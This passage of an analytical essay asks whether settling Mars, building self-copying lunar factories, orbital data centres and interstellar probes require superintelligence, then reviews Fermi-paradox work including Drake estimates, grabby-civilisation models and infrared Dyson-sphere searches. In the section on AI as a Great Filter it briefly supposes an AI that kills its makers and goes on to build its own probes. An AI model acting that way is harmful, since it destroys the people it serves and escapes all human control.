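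Estimates of how many people a settlement needs range from 22 to a billion, mainly because they are answers to different questions. In a 2023 computer model from George Mason University, 22 people could keep a Martian outpost going with regular supplies from Earth. In 2020 the French engineer Jean-Marc Salotti put the minimum at 110 by comparing the hours of work needed for survival with the hours settlers have. The physicist Gerard O'Neill thought an orbiting colony needed more than 10,000 people to cover its costs. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, talks of a million for a self-sustaining city. The novelist Charles Stross guessed in 2010 that keeping up present-day technology takes between 100 million and a billion people, since people have to make the chips, the medicines and the machines that make them.

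Only the larger numbers apply to a settlement that could keep its technology if it lost contact with Earth. The Space Review's *Diversifying our planetary portfolio* describes the task as shrinking today's global industries into a compact package that far fewer people can run. If machines did 99 of every 100 jobs, Stross's lower figure would fall from 100 million people to one million. Robert Zubrin, an engineer and perhaps the best-known advocate of settling Mars, argues in *The New World on Mars* (2024) that a shortage of workers would push settlers to invent such machines.

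The science writer Adam Becker argues in *More Everything Forever* (2025) that Earth would be a better place to live than Mars even after an asteroid strike like the one that killed the dinosaurs. That is a good reason to doubt that a Martian city is the best refuge, but it does not show that people could not build one.

Superintelligence would therefore help a human settlement, but this evidence does not show that it is necessary. Robots with ordinary human skill would ease the shortage of workers just as well, and answering the biological questions depends more on time and animal experiments than on exceptional intelligence. The Weinersmiths also worry about who would own the land and whether rival claims would lead to war, which are matters for governments to resolve.

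### The price of reaching orbit

In his 2007 talk, Vinge complained of launch prices of $5,000 to $10,000 per kilogram, or about $8,000 to $16,000 in 2026 money. The tenfold cut he demanded would bring the 2026 figures down to about $800 to $1,600.

The usual figure for today is well above that. Nexithon Technologies' *The Launch-Price Paradox* (2026) gives the list price of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket as about $69.85 million for 22 tonnes, or roughly $3,175 per kilogram. But Falcon 9 lifts that much only when SpaceX discards the whole rocket. When the first stage returns to land, the payload is about 17.5 tonnes, which raises the price to about $4,000 per kilogram. Customers with small satellites pay even more, since SpaceX's shared flights cost $7,000 per kilogram in 2026, up from $5,000 in 2019.

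So the list price has fallen to between a half and a fifth of the price Vinge criticized. SpaceX pays less to launch its own satellites than it charges customers. One of its managers put the full cost of a Falcon 9 launch at $28 million in 2020, or about $2,000 per kilogram in today's money. That is close to a tenfold cut from the top of Vinge's range.

Comparisons over longer periods are less reliable. Brown (2026), in *Sending a kilogram to orbit cost roughly $55,000*, warns that the usual figures for the Space Shuttle, Falcon 9 and SpaceX's new Starship rocket measure different things. For instance, the prospectus cites NASA for a fall in launch costs from a historical average of $18,500 per kilogram to $2,700 with the first Falcon 9 in 2010. But that rocket lifted only about ten tonnes for around $50 million, or close to $5,000 per kilogram. The $2,700 figure fits a later, more powerful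 version.

AI had almost no part in the change. SpaceX credits reusable rockets and making most parts itself. The boosters land themselves, but they do so with software that finds a path to the landing pad by repeatedly solving equations of flight written by engineers. SpaceX first landed one in 2015, long before AI could help much with engineering. The company also had the kind of customer Vinge had asked for. In December 2008, nearly two years after his talk, NASA promised it $1.6 billion for twelve cargo flights to the space station.

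Launch prices may not keep falling on their own. Russell (2026), in *The Era of Cheap, Price-Per-Kilo Launch is Over, Launchers Say*, reports that rival companies want to price launches differently as SpaceX winds down Falcon 9. Starship, its replacement, has no published price. SpaceX aims to cut the historical cost by at least 99 percent, to under $200 per kilogram, but Brown notes that the lowest projections depend on reusing the entire rocket, flying it often and filling it every time. Human engineers are working on this now, so cheap launch does not depend on a superintelligence either.

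### Factories that build factories

The idea of a self-copying factory is much older than modern AI. John von Neumann imagined a machine in a sea of spare parts, following instructions on a tape. It picks up parts one at a time, throws back the wrong ones and joins the right ones until it has built a second machine. Then it copies the tape and switches the new machine on. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes the machine as doing all this "without really understanding what it is doing".

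Copying therefore requires no great intelligence if somebody supplies the parts. On the Moon, the machine would have to make its parts out of rock and dust. A ten-week NASA summer study in 1980, which Freitas and Gilbreath edited, proposed landing a 100-tonne "seed" factory there that would mine the ground, make products and build copies of itself. The team hoped one would be working early in the twenty-first century.

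The main technical problem is closure, which means making every part and material the factory needs without imports. Suppose 4 percent of each 100-tonne copy had to come from Earth. The first copy would need four tonnes, which is easy to launch. But if the number of factories doubled every year, there would be about a million after twenty years, and the half-million built in the final year would need two million tonnes of imports. In 2025 SpaceX launched 2,213 tonnes, more than anyone else.

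The NASA team relied on people rather than a brilliant machine to solve this. Its factory was to be remotely controlled and reprogrammable, and people would redesign later copies from Earth. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of the field, lists several ways of dividing the work between people and machines. The computer on the Moon could simply pass on commands from workers on Earth, or it could handle routine tasks while people supervised. People could also live in the factory and help it copy itself.

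*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016; first published in 2013) describes a later model that starts smaller, with 7.7 tonnes of diggers, refineries, 3D printers and robots landed on the Moon. These machines could not copy themselves. They would build a second generation that was cruder and two and a half times as heavy, because the first metals made from lunar soil would be poor. Later generations would improve, much as industry on Earth did after 1700, but people on Earth would supply the knowledge.

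Electronics would come from Earth at first. The third generation would make 90 percent of its own electronics, the fourth 95 percent, the fifth 99 percent and the sixth all of them. If each generation took two years, the Moon would have an independent industry after little more than a decade. Building at full speed would require 41 tonnes from Earth and end with as much as 40,000 tonnes of equipment and 100,000 humanoid robots. Building at half speed would require 12 tonnes and end with 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 robots.

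Metzger and colleagues also estimate how intelligent the robots must be, using a scale devised by the roboticist Hans Moravec. An "insect" robot gives fixed responses to its sensors. A "lizard" recognises objects, a "mouse" learns from success and failure, a "monkey" keeps a mental model of the world and of others in it, and a "human" reasons about the unexpected. They think the robots would need only mouse-level intelligence by the end of the work on the Moon, and monkey-level robots might go on to the asteroid belt. Human-level robots would be needed only much farther away, for example to build a laboratory on Pluto, many hours from help.

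This scale understates the difficulty, because mice and monkeys can't repair a chemical plant. In the model, human operators and programmers supply the missing skill. That is practical on the Moon, where the signal delay is only a few seconds, but not in the asteroid belt, where a round trip can take up to an hour.

Some of the engineering assumptions are also optimistic. The baseline case has each printer producing half a kilogram of parts an hour, while commercial machines at the time produced 0.10 to 0.15. At that speed a generation might take ten years instead of two, though casting parts in moulds could make up much of the difference. Chips are a bigger worry, because one of today's most advanced chip-printing machines weighs about 150 tonnes, nearly as much as all the lunar equipment in the half-speed case. Metzger and colleagues would accept much cruder chips, but even those require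 very pure materials and many processes.

They left out the cost of developing the technology. A later paper, *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016), puts the combined cost of that development and a lunar outpost at less than 30 percent of the total civil space budgets of the space station's partner countries. Governments could afford this but have not chosen to fund it.

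In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson start with the whole economy on Earth instead of a seed on the Moon. They expect three stages. First, AI directs human workers and raises physical output perhaps tenfold within a few years. Next, robots replace the workers, and factories and robots together double about once a year using technology that already exists. Finally, microscopic machines might double in days or weeks.

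AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* reaches a similar figure for fully automated industry from official tables of what American industries buy from one another. The buildings and equipment in the United States are worth about three times the country's annual output. By a rough calculation, if people consumed nothing and put all their output into more of the same, this stock would grow by about 28 percent a year after wear and tear and double in nearly three years. But houses, roads and offices make up much of it, and many machines stand idle at night. A robot economy could do without most of the buildings and run its machines around the clock, so doubling in one year is plausible.

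According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and production was doubling every six months. A shortage of precision gears would limit production to about 500,000 a year for now. Production of all kinds of robots combined doubled only about every three years.

The table compares the intelligence each proposal requires.

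| Proposal | Starting point | Intelligence of the machines | Work left to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freitas and Gilbreath | 100 tonnes on the Moon | Programmed automation | Redesign and control from Earth |
| Metzger and colleagues | 7.7 tonnes on the Moon | Up to mouse level on the Moon, higher beyond it | Operating the robots at first, then supervising |
| *The Industrial Explosion*, second stage | The economy on Earth | Human level in every job | None that is essential |

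None of them needs a superintelligence. More generally, industry on Earth suggests that human-level machines would be enough, because it already makes all its own parts and people of ordinary intelligence run it. Enough robots with the same abilities could in principle do this elsewhere, if the materials are there.

Superintelligence would still be very helpful. It could find simpler ways to make chips or design a much lighter seed, and the microscopic machines in Hadshar and Davidson's last stage may well be beyond human designers. It may also arrive before large-scale industry in space, because machines able to do every human job could do AI research too, and superhuman minds might appear while the first lunar factory was still being built. As with Vinge's remark about interplanetary empires, that would mean superintelligence came earlier, not that industry in space required it.

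### AI as a reason to leave Earth

AI may also come to depend on industry in space, creating the demand for it. In Kurzweil's account, this happens after computers have nearly filled the solar system. SpaceX expects it within a few years, because data centres need electricity faster than power companies can supply it.

SpaceX absorbed xAI, Musk's AI company, on 2 February 2026. In its June prospectus, SpaceX says that solar panels in space can produce more than five times as much energy per unit area as panels on the ground, and that it could start launching AI satellites as early as 2028. It aims to add 100 gigawatts of computing a year. To raise that to a terawatt a year, it plans a Moon base with an electromagnetic launcher that would send cargo into space without rockets. It expects this eventually to lead to a type II civilisation, one that uses the sun's entire output. Even at a terawatt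 a year, matching that output would take about 380 trillion years, so reaching it depends on factories that build more factories.

In November the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, approved Starmind, SpaceX's constellation of up to a million orbital data centres. The FCC cited growing demand for "super-intelligence computing" in its decision (David, 2026, *SpaceX “Starmind” Constellation*). The satellites would be 70 to 75 metres long (Szondy, 2026, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*). A few days later Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, unveiled a version of its computing platform that it had redesigned for space with SpaceX (Jewett, 2026, *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX*). The start-up Starcloud had already put one of Nvidia's data-centre chips into orbit in November 2025,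 and Google plans two test satellites for 2027.

In *Starmind*, Canales (2026) expects a pilot fleet at most. The licence requires only one satellite by November 2033. Regulators have approved or cleared about 145 Starship launches a year, and the rocket has reached orbit only twice. Canales used to work for Viasat, a competitor that tried to block the licence, but SpaceX's own numbers support the doubt about launches. The company says 100 gigawatts of satellites would weigh about a million tonnes. Launching that much each year, at 100 tonnes per Starship, would take 10,000 launches, or 27 a day. The launches cleared so far could carry about 1.5 gigawatts a year.

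Cooling a satellite is possible in principle, and the main difficulty is weight. A satellite has no air or water to carry heat away, so it has to radiate it. A panel at 27°C, radiating from both sides, sheds about 830 watts per square metre. A satellite using 100 kilowatts would need about 120 square metres of radiator, as well as about 300 square metres of solar panels. SpaceX wants to fit that into a single tonne. If the panels and radiators weighed 2.4 kilograms per square metre, they would leave no weight for the chips.

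Canales also reviewed four independent cost models, in which computing in orbit costs between one and a half and more than three times as much as on the ground. Launch accounts for much of the difference. At SpaceX's target weight, each kilowatt of computing weighs ten kilograms, so launching it at Falcon 9's list price would cost about $32,000. A complete AI data centre on the ground, including its chips, costs roughly $40,000 per kilowatt. The main saving in orbit is electricity, and a kilowatt used continuously for five years at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour costs about $3,500. The launch price would therefore have to fall to about $350 per kilogram for that saving to cover it. Google's researchers reached a similar conclusion in 2025, with a threshold of about $200 per kilogram. SpaceX itself says its AI satellites "need full Starship reusability to be economically compelling".

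So far, SpaceX has put far more money into computing on the ground. Of its $10.1 billion in capital spending in the first quarter of 2026, $7.7 billion went to AI and $1.1 billion to rockets and spacecraft. The news site SpaceWar notes that Anthropic is renting the company's computers in Memphis for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and argues that SpaceX would not sign such a lease if it expected computers in orbit to replace them so soon. The lease is weaker evidence than the spending, because either side can cancel with 90 days' notice and the Memphis computers would still be useful after the first satellites were in orbit.

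An industrial explosion would make the physical pressure to leave Earth much stronger. If energy use doubled every year, after six years the waste heat would equal about 1 percent of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. That would warm the planet about as strongly as all the carbon dioxide people have added to the air so far. Solar power on the ground would add much less heat, but after about thirteen doublings, industry would need all the sunlight the Earth absorbs. Forethought's *How fast is post AGI growth*, an interview about the estimate of yearly doubling, also covers these thermodynamic limits and argues that competition would make it hard for anyone to choose slower growth.

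AI could help the space industry before any machine is superhuman, by giving rocket companies the large, steady customer that Vinge wanted governments to provide. But launch would have to become cheap first, and in 2026 building on the ground is still much cheaper than in space.

### Ships to other stars

Reaching another star requires a fast, reliable ship. Voyager 1 would take about 75,000 years to cover the distance to the nearest star. In the 1970s, volunteers from the British Interplanetary Society designed a much faster ship, Daedalus, which would reach 12 percent of the speed of light and fly past Barnard's Star after about fifty years, with no way to stop. It would need 50,000 tonnes of fusion fuel, some of it from Jupiter's atmosphere, and robots to repair it on the way. People cannot build it today because they lack a working fusion engine and an industry around Jupiter, but machines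 with human-level intelligence might provide both.

A crewed ship would be slower and would have to solve every problem a settlement faces, but without soil, sunlight or rescue. The anthropologist Cameron Smith calculated in 2014 that a 150-year voyage should carry at least 14,000 people, and preferably about 40,000, for the population to stay genetically healthy. The crew could deal with surprises, so the ship would not need human-level AI. It would need life support and a society that lasted for generations, and no one has kept either going in a sealed space for more than about two years.

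The case for needing superintelligence is strongest for small self-copying probes like the ones Armstrong and Sandberg proposed for reaching other galaxies. Even at the nearest star, a probe would wait more than eight years for an answer from Earth, so it would have to solve problems on its own. It would also have to make every part of its copies, including the chips, because Earth could not supply them. Human-level intelligence might be enough to run the probe, but human engineers may never be able to fit that intelligence and a whole industry into 30 grams. Evolution did produce compact self-copying things without any intelligence, but it took billions of years.

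Superintelligence is helpful for travel to the stars in general, but no one has shown that it is necessary. It would matter most for making probes small, fast and cheap enough to send in large numbers. A civilisation without it could still send heavier, slower machines, and could wait for them to arrive if it lasted for many thousands of years.

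## What the silence of the sky says about expansion after a singularity

If other civilisations have already expanded into space as Kurzweil expects ours to, astronomers may be able to see the results. The Milky Way is more than ten billion years old, and even probes moving at 1 percent of the speed of light could cross it in about ten million years. A civilisation that went through a singularity a billion years ago and then expanded should therefore be visible from Earth or already here, but astronomers have found no sign of one.

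This inference assumes that other civilisations reached a singularity long before us, and that at least one of them then expanded on a large scale. The silence is evidence that these assumptions are not both true, but it does not show which is false. Kurzweil concluded that nobody reached a singularity before us. Vinge supposed that others may have done so and become too strange for us to deal with.

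### Vinge and Kurzweil on the silence

In the 1995 Wired interview, Kelly asked Vinge whether he saw evidence that a singularity was coming. Vinge replied that the singularity might explain the Fermi paradox. He knew of two explanations for the silence: civilisations exterminate themselves, or they become so weird that there is no way to interact with them. He had come to find the second more convincing because he could see humans becoming weird "before my very eyes".

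Ten years later, in his slides for the USENIX talk, Vinge called the singularity "the dual of Fermi's Paradox" without explaining why. In mathematics, a dual is a counterpart made by exchanging the roles of two things. He may have meant that we find nobody in space who has gone ahead of us and cannot foresee where we are going ourselves.

The silence is weak evidence for a singularity, which is what Kelly had asked about. Many other things could explain it, including that there are no other civilisations to hear. And if nobody can predict what civilisations do after a singularity, a sky full of signals would have fit Vinge's view equally well. Incomprehensible thinking could explain why nobody talks to us, but a civilisation that thought that way would still give off heat, which we could detect with a telescope without understanding its source.

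Kurzweil used the silence in the opposite way. In his 2002 talk, he predicted that SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, would fail, and called this a very important failure because a negative finding can be as profound as a positive one. He reasoned that if civilisations are common, they must have arisen at different times over billions of years. In his 2005 book, he added that a civilisation with radio needs a century, or two at most, to reach type II and use its star's whole output. If the ages of civilisations were spread evenly over a billion years, only about one in five million would be within two centuries of its first radio. Nearly all the others would be far more powerful than we are, and the skies "should be ablaze with intelligent transmissions".

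Kurzweil extrapolated his figure of two centuries from the progress of one civilisation that has not yet reached type II, but his argument does not depend on that figure. Even if the step to type II took 100,000 years, only one civilisation in ten thousand would be partway through it at any given time.

He also rejects the idea that all other civilisations destroyed themselves or chose to hide, because billions of them would have had to do so without exception. He concludes that we are probably alone and "in the lead". If there is a way round the speed of light, as he would bet, this conclusion applies to the entire universe, since distance would no longer explain why nobody has arrived. If not, others could exist so far away that their light has not reached us.

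Kurzweil explains how an ordinary planet could have come first by appealing to the anthropic principle, the observation that we could only find ourselves in a universe that permits life. Likewise, he says, if we were not here in the lead, we would not be noticing it. But a civilisation that came second could notice its position too, so his argument also needs the assumption that the leader would have prevented the second from arising.

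### The Drake estimate

The usual way to estimate the number of civilisations is an equation that the astronomer Frank Drake devised, which multiplies a series of fractions. Drake himself arrived at about ten thousand civilisations in the galaxy, and Carl Sagan at about a million. Kurzweil chose lower values:

| Factor | Kurzweil's value |
|---|---|
| Stars in the galaxy | 100 billion |
| Share of stars with planets | 0.5 |
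| Share of those able to support life | 0.1 |
| Share of those where life begins | 0.01 |
| Share of those where intelligence evolves | 0.05 |
| Share of those that develop radio | 0.5 |
| Share of the galaxy's lifetime spent broadcasting | 0.000001 |

The product is 1.25 civilisations, and, as Kurzweil remarks, we already know of one.

This estimate does not fit the rest of Kurzweil's account. For the last factor, he assumes that an average civilisation broadcasts for 10,000 years in a galaxy ten billion years old. Without that factor, the equation gives 1.25 million civilisations that developed radio at some time in the galaxy's history. By his reasoning, each of them should have reached type II within two centuries and then spread. For us to be the first, the product of the other factors would have to be about a million times smaller. He acknowledges that the equation cannot support a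 strong argument either way and mainly shows how uncertain the estimates are. His belief that we are alone therefore depends on the silence, and the estimate of 1.25 does not support it.

### Why multiplying single guesses misleads

The silence of the sky seems paradoxical only to someone who was confident that other civilizations existed. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that this confidence comes from using a single value for each term in the Drake equation, as if that value were known.

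"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives a simplified example. Suppose nine factors determine the chance that a civilisation arises around a star, and all we know about each factor is that it lies between 0 and 0.2. Using the midpoint, 0.1, for all nine gives one chance in a billion per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then contain about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it contains none is about 4 in 10^44. If we instead draw each factor at random from its range and repeat this many times, the galaxy is empty about 21 percent of the time. The results differ because a few low draws are enough to make the product tiny, and using only the midpoints leaves out that possibility.

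Sandberg and colleagues applied this method to the real equation in two ways. First they combined published estimates of each factor at random, which gave a 30 percent chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 10 percent chance that we are alone in the observable universe. Then they used their own ranges, based on what scientists know about each factor, and the chances rose to 52 and 38 percent. The average number of civilisations per galaxy was 27 million, but the median was 0.32, because a small share of the possibilities have very many civilisations and pull the average up.

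Most of the uncertainty concerns the origin of life. Nobody knows how much suitable chemistry a young planet has, how long it lasts, or how often it produces something that can evolve. Sandberg and colleagues let the rate vary so widely that one standard deviation covers 50 powers of ten, centred on one origin of life per habitable planet. For now, an empty galaxy should not greatly surprise anyone. But the range reflects ignorance, so a laboratory that found an easy route from chemistry to life could narrow it and restore much of the Fermi paradox.

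### Expansion that arrives soon after its light

In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) model what fast expansion would look like from a planet it had not yet reached. They define "grabby" civilisations as ones that expand at a steady speed, visibly change the space they occupy, and prevent new civilisations from arising there, and they call all others "quiet". The model doesn't include a singularity, but Kurzweil's sixth epoch would fit the definition of grabby.

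Humanity seems to have appeared surprisingly early. If evolution must pass through n very unlikely steps to produce a civilisation, the chance of completing them all within a time T is proportional to T^n. Biologists use the same formula for cancer, which appears when one cell has collected several rare mutations. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance. Small stars can burn for trillions of years, so most civilisations should appear on their planets in the distant future. Hanson and colleagues calculate that more than 99 percent of advanced life would arise after today, unless there are fewer than three unlikely steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

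The grabby civilisations model explains why humanity appeared so early in the universe's history. If these expanding civilisations will soon fill the universe, any civilisation that arises in empty space must do so before then. This supplies the step missing from Kurzweil's anthropic argument, but it leads to a different conclusion, that we need not be the first. In the model, grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe but have not yet reached us.

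If expanding civilisations exist, we may not see them because they travel so fast. Suppose they expand at a fraction v/c of the speed of light. Ignoring the expansion of space, a share (v/c)³ of those that started long enough ago for their light to have reached us would also have arrived by now. At half the speed of light, one in eight would have arrived, and we would see the other seven approaching. At 99 percent of the speed of light, 97 percent would already be here, and people would not exist to look for them. Observers should therefore usually expect an empty sky if expansion is very fast. From the empty sky, Hanson and colleagues infer that grabby civilisations, if they exist, expand at more than half the speed of light. They estimate that our descendants would meet such a civilisation 200 million to 2 billion years from now.

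They also calculate that we should expect even one other quiet civilisation to have ever existed in our galaxy only if fewer than one in ten thousand becomes grabby. To expect one in the galaxy now, if each lasts a million years, the figure would have to be below one in ten million. If humanity is typical, the same odds apply to us, so evidence of a quiet neighbour would suggest that people are less likely to settle the stars.

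The number of hard steps is the weakest part of the model, because it comes from the history of one planet. Estimates are about twelve when based on how long life took to appear on Earth and about four when based on how long the planet will remain habitable. In 2025 Daniel Mills and colleagues argued in *Science Advances* that there may have been no hard steps at all, and that complex life mainly had to wait for conditions such as enough oxygen. Without hard steps, the date of our arrival is much less surprising and doesn't need a deadline to explain it. The empty sky can't confirm the model either, since Hanson and colleagues used it to set the speed at which civilizations expand.

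### Searches for waste heat

A civilisation that collects starlight has to release nearly all of that energy as heat, which at ordinary temperatures leaves as infrared light. Freeman Dyson proposed in 1960 that astronomers look for this light, a method that works whether or not the civilisation wants to contact us. The main instrument so far has been WISE, a NASA satellite that mapped the entire sky in infrared in 2010.

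In *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, Griffith, Wright and colleagues (2015) searched about 100,000 galaxies for waste heat from civilisations that had spread through whole galaxies. The only earlier published search had covered 163. They found that no civilisation in these galaxies could be turning more than 85 percent of the starlight into waste heat. In 50 galaxies the infrared light was strong enough to allow for more than 50 percent, but new stars wrapped in dust produce the same glow, and they expected that to be the explanation. They also checked 1,732 sources from two surveys of hydrogen gas and found none that were dark in visible light and bright in infrared, as a galaxy full of starlight collectors would be.

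This is the most direct test so far of Kurzweil's sixth epoch, in which intelligence saturates the matter and energy it reaches. Nobody appears to have done that in those galaxies, at least with machines that run between about –170 and 330°C. The survey could have missed colder machines. Computers use less energy per step when they are cold, so an advanced civilisation might radiate its heat from a huge area at perhaps –240°C, mostly at wavelengths too long for WISE to detect. The survey could also have missed a civilisation that used a tenth of its galaxy's light.

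Other astronomers have looked for collectors around single stars. In *Project Hephaistos*, Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024) began with about five million stars within 1,000 light-years, of which about 320,000 had usable measurements in the two longest WISE wavelengths. They compared these with 220,745 models of stars partly covered by collectors, and about 11,000 stars matched well. They then used a neural network to help remove stars in dusty clouds, and also removed faint, variable and blended sources. Seven stars remained, all red dwarfs, which are small and dim and seldom have much warm dust. The researchers did not claim to have found alien engineering, and said that brightness measurements alone could not prove it.

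The most likely alternative is a chance alignment with a distant galaxy. WISE images are so blurred that a galaxy almost directly behind a star merges with it. In some galaxies, so much hot dust hides the central black hole that the galaxy is bright only at the longer WISE wavelengths, where the seven stars showed more light than expected. The astronomer Andrew Blain estimated in 2024 that these galaxies are common enough to account for all seven candidates.

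Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* by checking whether the extra infrared light was centred on the star. By then, astronomers studying the spectra of Hephaistos stars had found three more candidates, bringing the total to ten. Astronomers had also already used radio telescopes to trace one star's excess infrared light to a black hole in a background galaxy more than five arcseconds away, an angle about the width of a small coin seen from a kilometre. The table gives the status of all ten candidates.

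| Number of candidates | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | Confirmed background galaxy |
| 2 | Infrared light centred on a separate object about three arcseconds from the star |
| 1 | Radio source typical of a galaxy, almost exactly behind the star |
| 2 | Possible contaminating objects nearby, but not where the infrared light is centred |
| 4 | No obvious contamination |

The four open cases are weaker than they sound, because a galaxy directly behind a star would have no measurable offset. Sharper images can separate some of these pairs, and *Project Hephaistos* (Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues, 2026) reports observations of two of the candidates with the James Webb Space Telescope. The telescope's programme does not include two of the four open cases. Even a confirmed swarm would leave the capability claim open, since we could not tell from its heat whether superintelligent machines or ordinary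 engineers had built it.

The surveys also miss forms of expansion that use little energy. Suazo and colleagues looked only for structures that intercept at least a tenth of a star's light. On Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, a swarm a hundredth that size could within months power launches to millions of galaxies. Griffith and colleagues note that we would need about 10^17 times our current area of solar panels to cover the sun, but our farthest probes would have to travel only a few thousand times as far to reach the nearest star. A civilisation might therefore send machines to other stars long before it had enough collectors for WISE to detect.

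### Turning inward

John Smart's transcension hypothesis is the best-developed explanation in which a singularity itself causes the silence. It holds that advanced civilisations turn inward, seeking ever denser and more efficient computers until they in effect leave the visible universe. As Kurzweil describes it, a civilisation saturates its own region, creates a new universe and moves there. No known physics provides a way to do that, but civilisations would only need to stay small and give off little heat to explain the silence.

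Kurzweil agrees that computing favours density, and he even suggests that a well-organised black hole would be the most powerful computer possible for its size. He doesn't accept that every civilisation would stop there. Smart's 2012 paper says that sufficiently advanced civilisations "invariably" leave, and the hypothesis does need a word that strong. Suppose M civilisations have gone through a singularity and each has an independent chance p of expanding. The chance that none of them expanded is

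(1 − p)^M

If ten civilisations came before us and each had a one in ten chance of expanding, the chance that none expanded would be about 35 percent. With the 1.25 million civilisations that Kurzweil's Drake values imply, each one's chance of expanding would have to be about one in a million to give a similar result. A general preference for compact computers could not make expansion that rare, because one dissenting group is enough to start it. There would have to be a reason not to expand that applies to every civilisation and every faction within it, and Smart has not shown that one exists.

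### Artificial intelligence as the filter

Michael Garrett, a radio astronomer who helped follow up the Hephaistos candidates, suggested in 2024 that artificial intelligence destroys civilisations. In his account, superintelligence arrives before a civilisation has secure settlements on more than one planet, so a technological civilisation typically lasts less than 200 years. AI would then be a "Great Filter", Hanson's term for a step that almost nothing gets past.

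A lifetime that short would explain why we hear no radio signals. If civilisations broadcast for 200 years instead of 10,000, Kurzweil's other values give an average of 0.025 broadcasting civilisations in the galaxy at any moment, so there would almost never be two at once. But a short lifetime does not explain why no machines have arrived, because an AI that killed its makers could still build its own probes and collectors, for the reasons Omohundro and Bostrom gave. An astronomer looking for waste heat could not tell the AI's swarm of collectors from one built by living beings.

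In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Ivliev (2026) argues that AI makes the Fermi paradox harder to resolve. Machines need no life support, can wait for thousands of years, and can fail in large numbers without ending the project. Accelerating a ten-kilogram probe to 1 percent of the speed of light takes about 12.5 gigawatt-hours, which a large power station produces in about half a day. Ivliev concludes that no old civilisation in our part of the galaxy ever had machines that could sustain an industry beyond their home planet.

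Garrett's explanation still works if the machines die too. A war fought with AI weapons might destroy both sides and everything they had built. Or an AI might become able to kill its makers while it still depended on them to run power stations and chip factories. But almost every civilisation would have to die before its AI became self-sufficient, because a single surviving machine industry could have filled the galaxy. The formula for M civilisations applies here as well.

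The machines might also survive and choose not to spread. According to Ivliev, Sergey Popov argued in 2026 that civilisations will leave large decisions to AI, and that a rational AI would see no point in expanding for prestige or romance. Ivliev replies that a rational AI would still want backups, scientific observations and a way to preserve what it knows. He expects it to meet these aims with a few inconspicuous probes in each star system rather than great swarms.

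That reply weakens his own inference from the silence, because people might not have noticed inconspicuous expansion. No telescope could have found a ten-kilogram object drifting in the asteroid belt, so the lack of sightings is weak evidence that there are none.

The silence is also poor evidence for a filter in our future. When Sandberg and colleagues took it into account, their median estimate of the chance that life begins on a suitable planet fell by a factor of between 7 and 10^37, while their median estimate of how long civilisations last fell by about half at most. Their initial estimate of the chance of life was so uncertain that rare life could easily explain an empty sky, with little need to assume that civilisations die early. They add that this could change if the share of civilisations we can detect were radically uncertain, but they assumed that it lies between 1 and 100 percent.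 Vinge's and Smart's explanations both imply a share of almost zero, so the calculation largely leaves out the possibility that a singularity makes civilisations invisible.

### How much a null result can support

How much the silence should change anyone's mind depends on what a search could have found. The table shows how Sandberg and colleagues' probabilities change with different kinds of negative evidence.

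| Evidence taken into account | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
| No civilisation found around 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% |
| No civilisation within about 60 light-years | 57% | 42% |
| No galaxy-wide civilisation in the 2015 infrared survey | 66% | 54% |
| No settlers have reached our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

Hearing nothing from nearby stars barely changes estimates of how many civilisations exist, because a galaxy with thousands of them could easily have none among the nearest thousand stars. The survey of 100,000 galaxies changes the estimates more, but how much depends on guessed probabilities. Sandberg and colleagues assumed a 50 percent chance that galaxy-wide civilisations are possible and, if they are, a 1 percent chance that any given civilisation becomes one.

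By far the strongest evidence that we are alone is that nobody has settled here, but it is strong only if civilisations that last long enough do settle the galaxy and we would recognise the result. This argument assumes that expansion is feasible and that somebody would attempt it, so the absence of settlers can't also be evidence for those claims.

Sandberg and colleagues allow for this by including a probability that the evidence fails systematically, so that the sky would look empty however many civilisations there were. Smart's hypothesis, Popov's rational machines and Ivliev's inconspicuous probes would all have roughly that effect. If the probability of such a failure is one in ten, the 99.6 percent in the last row falls to about 90 percent. If it is one in two, the figure falls to about two-thirds, not far above the 52 percent they started with before taking the empty sky into account.
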